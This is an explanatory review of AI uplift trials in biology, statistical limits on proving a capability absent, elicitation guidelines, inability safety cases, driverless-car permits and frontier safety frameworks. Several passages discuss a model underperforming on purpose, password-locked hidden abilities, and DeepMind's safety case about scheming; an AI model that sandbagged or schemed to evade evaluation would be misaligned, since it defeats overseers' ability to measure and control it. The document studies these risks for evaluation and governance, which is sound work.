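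The trial does rule out the 27% success rate that the forecasters expected with models. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But the forecasters also expected 12% of the internet group to succeed, so their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval. The forecasters therefore clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with a model's help, but the trial doesn't show whether they were wrong about how much the models helped.

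Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and a trial of this size would very probably have detected that difference. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

To get more out of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that using a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The best guess is a modest benefit, but there may be none, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely. An upper limit on the ratio is more reassuring when the starting rate is low. Even if models multiplied a success rate of 6.6% by 2.62, about five in six novices would still fail.

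### A computer-based trial with a different result

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported large uplift on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with the internet alone. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding or design task each, with or without models.

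Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions on which o3 had beaten the virologists, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts using the internet scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts is less reliable than the one between novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

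As in the medical trial, models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. On most of the tests, participants would have done better to give each question to the best model and copy its answer. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

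Models gave no uplift on one task set, a long virology design problem, where people scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. The result is also hard to interpret because the instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to help.

### Physical skill or bad advice?

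The two biology trials differed in several conditions at once.

| Condition | Active Site | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hands-on, in a laboratory | Questions, design and coding at a computer |
| Measure of success | All three core tasks completed | Score on each task set |
| Time | Up to 156 hours in total | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Models | Mid-2025, safety classifiers off | Mostly the same generation, safeguards on |
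| Participants | Mostly undergraduates, half in biological fields | Ten people from outside science, 47 with science backgrounds; some had experience of testing models |

The models can't explain much of the difference, since both groups had o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 for at least part of the study. Time doesn't explain it in any simple way either, because the laboratory participants had far more of it. Experience of testing models may have helped some of Zhang and colleagues' participants. The measure of success also matters, because anyone who failed one core task in the laboratory failed the whole sequence, however much a model had helped with the other two.

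The obvious explanation is physical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, takes the two trials as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. It was not a trial, but it found that researchers use AI a great deal and that it helps less in the laboratory.

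The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, by watching and practising. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where models seemed to help most. Models gave no visible advantage in assembling DNA, even though part of that task is analysis that people can do entirely on a computer.

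Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the participants' notebooks and conversations that one reason was their choice of materials and methods. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials for the DNA task, but only 29 went into their last attempt with a choice of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve finished, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 29 (41%). The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, which implied a rate of 12 out of 56 (21%) and suggested that most had failed at the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

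The models had often given the novices incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, even if novices' manual skills have not improved.

It is hard to say how much more. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest. If so, the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with good advice. Only 18% of the internet group finished the task, though they had no chatbot to mislead them. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving some participants a correct plan and counting how many carry it out, much as Hu and colleagues gave models the correct answers to earlier steps.

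Some participants may also have used the models badly. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging novices to use them more might not have helped.

### Are novices the right people to test?

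Someone with a degree in biology can ask more precise questions than a novice and is more likely to spot a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more from models for this reason. If so, a model could become dangerous in their hands well before any trial with novices showed an effect.

The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths, a country of 100 million people would have an average of 100 such people, but only 0.1 among its 100,000 trained biologists. This calculation assumes that training is unrelated to motive and ignores that a biologist is much more likely to succeed. If a novice is a thousand times less likely to succeed, novices add less to the danger than they would if everyone were equally likely to succeed.

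The existing trials can't settle which group gains more. Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence that prior experience in biology changed the effect of models on how well participants grew cells, but they had recruited people with very little experience, so experience didn't vary much. Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise doesn't guarantee good use of a model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

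Luca Righetti of METR, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, agrees that the trial directly tested only one threat, an untrained person working with AI. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because those trials will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when a team is designing something new than when it is following an established method. Righetti also warns that a trial measures the model's ability and the participants' skill with it together. It may understate what people will do with the same model a few months later, once they have had practice and other companies have built tools around it.

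### How quickly the results date

The medical trial collected its data between August and October 2024, so its models were well over a year old when the results appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit or whether the gap between the model and its users would only grow.

Models can also change during a trial. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies and sorted their difficulties into nine kinds. The only one they consider specific to language models is keeping the treatment the same throughout a trial. Both biology trials added new models partway through. This makes a trial more realistic, since real users would switch too, but its result then applies to a mixture of models. The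 comparison group also changes as AI becomes part of search engines and other everyday tools, and people with no experience of it become harder to find.

METR's Righetti accepts that trials can't keep up with every model release. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. He proposes running one about every six months, testing several models together, and using the results to check whether quicker benchmarks are still a good guide. He also argues that old trials remain somewhat useful. Before Active Site's, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do the work with the internet alone, and later trials can now start from a measured figure.

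In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift trials with more advanced models as future work. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They did not have the evidence that many participants had failed because of bad advice, and that evidence is a reason to expect a higher figure.

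Righetti's timetable also depends on being able to act on a late result. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten safeguards within weeks. It can't do that for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so its trial would have to come before release.

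## Showing that a capability is absent

Before a company releases a model's weights, it needs good evidence that the model lacks certain abilities. Such evidence is hard to get because a failure reveals less about what a model can do than a success does. If a model breaks into a test server once, it can do so under those conditions, provided that the answer hadn't leaked and the grading was correct. But if it fails 20 times, it might still succeed on the next attempt or with another prompt.

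Evaluators can occasionally show that a capability is absent without running a test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose architecture and training data show that it can't process audio. This holds only for the bare model, since a scaffold with a transcription program would let it work with audio. Evaluators can answer very few questions about hacking or biology from architecture, so they have to run tests and count failures.

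### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
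| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The studies of scaffolds and token budgets commonly use five attempts per task. A model that fails all five may still be able to solve the task nearly half the time.

An attacker may also try more than once. If an evaluator sees 20 failures and no successes, the success rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of any success is below 5%, the evaluator needs to see about 58 failures, and no successes, for each attempt the attacker will make.

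All these limits apply only to the conditions sampled. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, bugs that let an attacker overwrite a program's memory. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Thousands more attempts with the old scaffold would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

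### Putting the burden of proof on absence

Most trials test the assumption that there is no effect. If the evidence against it is too weak, the result is "not significant", which readers easily mistake for "no effect". In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat absence as a claim that needs its own one-sided test. The evaluator sets a safety threshold, such as a 1% success rate, and may call the capability absent only if the results would be improbable at that rate or above. They report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

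Their sequential method checks the evidence after every attempt and needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. A fixed-size test takes 628 attempts and passes the model if it succeeds no more than twice. In a sequential test, she updates a ratio after each attempt: the probability of the results so far at the lower rate, divided by their probability at the higher rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. She stops and passes the model if the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), which takes 326 attempts if all of them fail, or stops and fails it if the ratio drops to 1/19.

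She can't get the same saving by extending a fixed test when she dislikes the result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), a paper on testing robots, warns that adding trials like this undermines the statistical guarantee. Suppose she plans 299 attempts, sees one success, and adds 174 attempts because a 473-attempt test allows one success. Under this procedure, a model with a true success rate of 1% will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

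Testing many abilities raises the error rate too. If ten abilities all sit exactly at the 1% threshold, and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly declared absent, the chance of at least one such error is 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by ten, which raises the required run of failures from 299 to 528. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for uplift trials, recommends lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because a strict correction makes it harder to declare uplift present in an ordinary trial, whereas in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test it makes it harder to declare an ability absent.

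*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within limits that the researchers set beforehand. If Active Site had decided in advance that only a fivefold uplift mattered, its laboratory trial would have been good evidence of absence, because the interval for the ratio between the groups had an upper limit of 2.62. If it had decided that a doubling mattered, the trial would have been inconclusive.

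### When more tests stop helping

For rare harms, even very large benchmarks give little evidence of absence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, should lower the odds that a model produces them at a given rate rather than at half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds tenfold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts, the size of the AdvBench set, cut the odds by only 23%. If the higher rate is below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts will not halve the odds. Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

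Making a test better at distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones helps much more than making it longer. Suppose a team of skilled testers would succeed with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If they fail, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, because failure is nine times as likely with a safe model. If they would succeed 90% of the time with either kind, their failure is no evidence that the model is safe. Kaur therefore objects to judging a method by its success rate alone.

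Kaur's rates are illustrative, but the experiments on models with a known hidden ability can help estimate real ones. If an elicitation method finds the hidden ability in nine out of ten locked models and never reports one that isn't there, a negative result divides the odds that a model has the ability by ten. That estimate applies to an ordinary model only if its abilities are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

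### A template for arguing that a model can't help hackers

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. An inability case is a safety case based on the claim that the system couldn't cause a given harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, from AISI and the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote a template for inability cases about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024).

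The argument starts from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into pieces that can each be tested. In one example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise wants to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To do this, the developer chooses capture-the-flag puzzles on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and measures how well people at each level do without the model. If apprentices solve 30% of the puzzles, for instance, the non-expert with the model must solve fewer than 30%.

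| Step | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the overall claim to particular threats | A model that can't help with the easiest attacks can't help with harder ones | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| From threats to test tasks | Failing the tasks means failing in reality | The developer picks tasks that the model does badly; skills combine in ways that separate tasks miss |
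| From tasks to a test setup | The setup covers how attackers would use the model | A person with technical skills builds an agent that does better than a person in conversation with the model |
| From results to ability | The evaluators brought out as much ability as the attacker could | Attackers have better training data or an unpublished scaffold; the model underperforms on purpose |

The assumption about the easiest attacks saves the developer from testing every threat, but it is doubtful because tasks may rank differently in difficulty for a model than for a person. On SWE-bench Verified, some of the repairs that all ten leading agents failed were ones that human raters had expected to take under fifteen minutes.

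Goemans and colleagues treat entirely new kinds of attack separately, since nobody can write a test for them. The developer must instead watch for such attacks and withdraw the model if they appear. The researchers concede that the harm might come too fast for the developer to respond, that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product, and that nobody can withdraw open weights.

The amount of elicitation required depends on the attacker, as in AISI's checklist. For the most capable attackers, such as a national intelligence service, Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators continue elicitation until they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement.

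Every step has to hold, so small doubts add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the template to a seven-part fragment of an argument. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be 48%. These figures assume that the parts are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. Several separate lines of evidence for the same claim would make the argument less fragile, but Barrett and colleagues still doubt that developers could reach such high confidence about uncertain future events.

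### Which failures count, and how much margin to leave

The template refers evaluators to METR's elicitation guidelines from 2024 for the last step. Evaluators can't try every improvement, so the guidelines have them first give the model basic training and good tools, then look at why it still fails. They sort the failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. The model refuses on ethical grounds, for example, or a bug cuts off its instructions.
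- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, for example.
- Trade-offs have a fix that would help on one task and might hurt on others. A browsing tool might need special code for one website, for example.

The evaluators first work on a set of practice tasks. On the final test, they must correct each spurious failure, rerun the task, or count it as a success. They let a real failure stand if they tried in good faith to fix that kind of failure on the practice tasks. They can handle failures that involve trade-offs either way. An outsider can then read the records of the runs and check how the evaluators sorted the failures. If removing or repeating runs significantly lowers the model's score, that is a sign of manipulation under the guidelines.

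The three kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. If a model runs out of tokens, the cause might be a wrongly set limit (spurious), a habit of checking every step too carefully (a trade-off) or bad estimates of how many tokens each approach will use (real). METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds behave differently.

A safety margin is meant to cover the capability someone might add after the test by improving the prompts or tools, or by stealing the weights and training the model further. To find out how large the margin should be, METR (2024) measured several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. Before OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions and use tools, it succeeded on 5% of them. That training raised the success rate to 30%. METR raised it to 38% with better prompts, better tools and a choice among eight possible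 actions at each step, but this gain was not statistically significant.

METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatic gains are hard to find once a developer has trained a model well. If a regulator's limit is 50% on such a test and a trained model scores 30%, the model passes easily with a margin of 8 points added to its score but fails with a margin of 26. An 8-point margin would have been far too small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, where a quick scaffold and the best public one were 29 points apart, or for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but these gaps are a good reason not to reuse a margin from one kind of task on another.

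METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they consider their margin sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and someone later compares the projected performance with what the model turned out to do. A record of such comparisons would support a margin better than any single experiment.

### Whose effort the evaluators must match

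Evaluators who want to know what a particular group of people could get out of a model do not need to find everything the model could do. Redwood Research describes the evaluators as substitutes for those people. If the evaluators are at least as good at drawing out dangerous performance as anyone in the group, their failure to do so puts an upper limit on the risk from that group.

This comparison is fairly simple in a fixed deployment, where neither the model nor its surroundings change. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who try to get dangerous help from the model. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse it, and they are probably more skilled. If the contractors fail, the terrorists probably will too. The developer can also give its team advantages that the public lacks, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training.

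People outside the company keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods, which a terrorist can copy. A developer whose model is still on its own servers can repeat the evaluation with the new methods and tighten access if the result is worse. With open weights, its team would have to match in advance everything the research community later discovers. The argument therefore fails for open weights unless the margin is large enough to cover years of improvement by other people.

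It also fails when the danger comes from the model acting by itself, because hiring more or better people doesn't show what the model might do without them. Training on human demonstrations may not bring out a model's best performance if the model works differently from people. Redwood notes that on one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training the agents to imitate the experts could have made them perform worse.

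### Does a map of conditions give an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish lower limits on ability but not upper ones. Evaluators see the best performance anyone has managed so far and have no principled way to tell whether a better one is possible. Like Redwood, Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. But they think current evaluations fall well short of this, and that evaluators would lose their advantage if the model's weights were stolen.

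In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend their assumptions. For an existing model, the developer assumes that it has considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the elicitation was adequate. Claims about future models need several more assumptions, including that some milder ability will appear early enough to serve as a warning. If a developer can't justify its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart propose that development stop. They think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so the rule would stop a lot of work on advanced models.

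A map of conditions records where success ends instead of relying on one setup, but it does not by itself show that a capability is absent, because each point is only the best result so far under those conditions. Testing all 15,625 combinations of six conditions with five settings each, at 299 attempts per combination, would also take about 4.7 million attempts.

An evaluator could instead draw a combination at random for each of 299 attempts. If all fail, she can be 95% confident that the *average* success rate over the combinations is below 1%. But an attacker needs only one combination that works. If one always works and the rest never do, the average is 0.006%, and the evaluator has a 98% chance of never drawing the one that works.

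Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove more general results of this kind. To estimate a model's average performance in each of m environments to within an error of ε, an evaluator may need a number of tests proportional to m/ε² if the environments have nothing in common. If they overlap, she can reuse the same tests for many of them, and the number is at most proportional to

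(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong estimate and V measures how badly a single mixture of test items represents the environments. V is 0 if all environments are the same and m − 1 if they share nothing. With 100 environments and a V of 1, the formula gives a fiftieth of the tests needed for 100 unrelated ones. But this requires the evaluator to know the environments in advance, and nobody knows next year's scaffolds.

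Wu and colleagues show that a limited number of tests can't in general guarantee a worst-case claim such as "no prompt brings this out", because the model may behave differently on a small set of inputs that nobody tried. A password-locked model is a real example. Fine-tuning can sometimes avoid this problem because it changes the model, while the proof covers only evaluators who query a fixed model.

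Barnett and Thiergart's argument therefore still applies to a map unless the evaluator assumes something about untested conditions, for example that success keeps falling as tasks become more demanding. She can at least test such an assumption on harmless tasks. If a product lets users change only the prompt, she also has far fewer conditions to make assumptions about.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it treated benchmark results as rough upper limits on what the model could do in practice. It did so because earlier agents had improved fairly smoothly and had rarely done as well in real work as on benchmarks, and because OpenAI had assured it that training had not given the model a reason to hide relevant information. This is a reasonable way to make a decision, but experience with earlier models is a weaker guide when a new one works differently or people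 find a much better way to use it.

### How inability cases have fared

*Safety Cases* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would work only for a while, because a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. In August 2024, AISI still considered capability evaluations sufficient to rule out certain severe risks from existing models, such as an irreversible loss of human control. The template's central claim about cyberattacks no longer holds for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview completed most of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

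Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. DeepMind argued that a model secretly working against its developers would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed Gemini didn't have both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in use. DeepMind had not specified whether the system included scaffolds, memory and tools.

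The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The incident shows that ordinary oversight can let through a change that causes enormous damage, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show that a scheming model could do the same without attracting attention.

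DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) illustrates how much a negative finding can depend on averaging. DeepMind concluded that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels. On tests of machine-learning research, the model's average was below the human baseline, but in two cases its best attempt beat the best solution by a human expert.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworked DeepMind's case so that it rests mainly on control, meaning safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model is capable of it. It lists a serious, unresolved doubt that scaffolds, tools and memory may add to the model's stealth, and finds a strong case for dropping the inability argument altogether. METR still evaluates capabilities, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying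 incidents inside AI companies, whether their agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A developer that can't show that a capability is absent can also act as if it were present. In 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the safeguards meant for models that can.

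## How oversight rules state the limits of a capability

Once a developer accepts that a model may have a dangerous capability, someone must decide who can use the model, with which tools and with which safeguards. Rules for general-purpose models mostly tie these decisions to a threshold. Regulators of driverless cars instead approve a car to drive in a list of conditions, and they can withdraw approval for one condition without taking the car off the road.

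### What a driverless-car permit covers

Engineers call this list an operational design domain. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, and its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including the environment, the time of day and the features of the road.

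Domains vary widely. The table shows two approvals that the California DMV (2026) listed on 5 November 2026 and the intended domain Waymo (2026) described in August.

| | Mercedes-Benz | Nuro | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways and highways in four regions, and two interstates | Two counties | All types, including freeways |
| Speed | 40 mph | 25–35 mph | All speed limits |
| Weather | No flooding, snowstorms, or heavy smoke, dust or fog | Dry or wet roads, light rain, light to moderate fog | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice |

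The manufacturer proposes the domain and must support it with evidence. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it certifies that its cars are designed so that they can't drive themselves outside the domain. It also lists the conditions in which they can't drive reliably and describes what a car will do when it meets one, such as pulling over and stopping. Before applying, the maker of an ordinary driverless car must complete at least 50,000 test miles throughout the domain and prepare a safety case. It needs a new approval to add a type of road, an area or different hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. That approval requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles.

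These distances are short for finding rare failures. By the calculation used for a run of failed attempts, 50,000 miles without a mistake are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one mistake every 16,700 miles. A car could complete the required mileage and still handle rare situations badly, such as a freeway with closed lanes.

### How Waymo lost the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars kept running on ordinary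 streets, but it suspended driverless freeway rides in other states too.

The DMV could act within a week because it doesn't legally have to wait for an accident. It can shrink a company's domain immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The DMV lifts the restriction once it concludes from the company's data that the problem is fixed. The state had adopted these rules only in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the new enforcement tools.

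Waymo had already tried once to fix the fault. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and later resumed the rides. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

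Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is compatible with the DMV's decision. If only one mile in 10,000 runs past a closed work zone, a car could behave dangerously at every such zone and still have an excellent average crash rate.

The ban covers much more than the fault, since most miles of freeway have no roadworks. A narrower rule against driving into work zones would have been useless because the cars were failing to respond properly to work zones. A limit on a system's use works only if the system, its maker or an inspector can tell when the condition applies. A car can check from a map whether it is on a freeway. For emergencies, the April rules let local officials mark an area as off limits, and the company must then direct its fleet away within two minutes. A similar message from road crews might allow a narrower restriction.

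### Why models are harder to license

A company that runs a model on its own servers can set something like an operating domain by choosing the model's tools, capping its tokens and checking who the customers are. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can no longer enforce these restrictions, so it can't certify that the model won't work outside approved conditions.

Limits can also serve different purposes. A car's domain restricts it to conditions where it has performed well, so untested roads are off limits. A hospital could restrict a diagnostic model in the same way. With misuse, the worry is that a model will perform *better* under untested conditions. A list of approved conditions doesn't address this unless something prevents attackers from creating other conditions.

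### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks from time to time, and the three biological thresholds below come from the 2025 versions.

| Developer | Threshold, in short | Conditions it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
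| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | The user's education | The user's time and money; how much help is significant |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | The user's background; a comparison with tools available in 2021 | The user's time and money; how much help is meaningful |
| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | The actor's resources; reference scenarios | The amount of resources; the probability and size of the harm |

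None of these thresholds specifies a token budget, a scaffold or a number of attempts. The companies' rules for testing cover some of these conditions, but don't commit to particular amounts. Anthropic committed to testing models without safety training and to considering the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker would have. OpenAI planned to use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind said it would add appropriate scaffolding.

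The best estimate from Active Site's laboratory trial was a modest but uncertain benefit. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful help", with no amount specified, so nobody can tell whether that benefit would cross it, or whether the uncertainty should count for or against the model.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this kind of vagueness throughout the industry. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds.

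One of the exceptions was OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself. It is met when an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. This is much easier to check than "meaningful help", but the company would still have to work out how much of any speed-up came from the model and how much from more staff or computing.

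Standards for safeguards included even fewer numbers. Anthropic's standard for one tier of models was that people with "realistic access levels and resources" should be very unlikely to get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Access and resources are the right conditions to name, but an auditor would need figures for both. No company committed to a measurable target, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards).

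Some frameworks also depended on what other companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to take competitors' safeguards into account. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, and it might lower its requirements. That may be right about one company's effect on total risk, but if every company reasons this way, standards can fall without any change in the models.

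Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company with good practices and a short document would score poorly. They also compared the frameworks with industries that have decades of experience. They found that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

### Elicitation duties in law

Vague thresholds matter more once they have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A developer could dispute almost any accusation if it had promised to act when its model gave "meaningful" help, but it would have less room to do so if it had promised to act when a success rate reached 20%. The law may therefore give developers a reason to avoid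 numerical thresholds.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, from July 2025, is more specific about elicitation than the thresholds are. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model, such as adjusting its computing budget, tools, scaffold and prompts, or fine-tuning it. Their elicitation must bring out at least as much capability as realistic misusers could, and it must match the model's expected use, for example by giving the model similar tools.

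The Code therefore covers most of the conditions in this field, including the actor. It doesn't set a token budget or state how skilled a realistic misuser is. Fixed numbers would soon have gone out of date because the largest useful budget keeps growing. But without them, two developers could test with very different budgets and both claim to have followed the Code. If each had to publish its budget and its assumptions about misusers, regulators could at least compare them.

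### Gains from outside the model

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that many rules assume a model's abilities depend mainly on its training. The paper calls improvements from other sources non-model gains and distinguishes three kinds that already matter.

| Kind of gain | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
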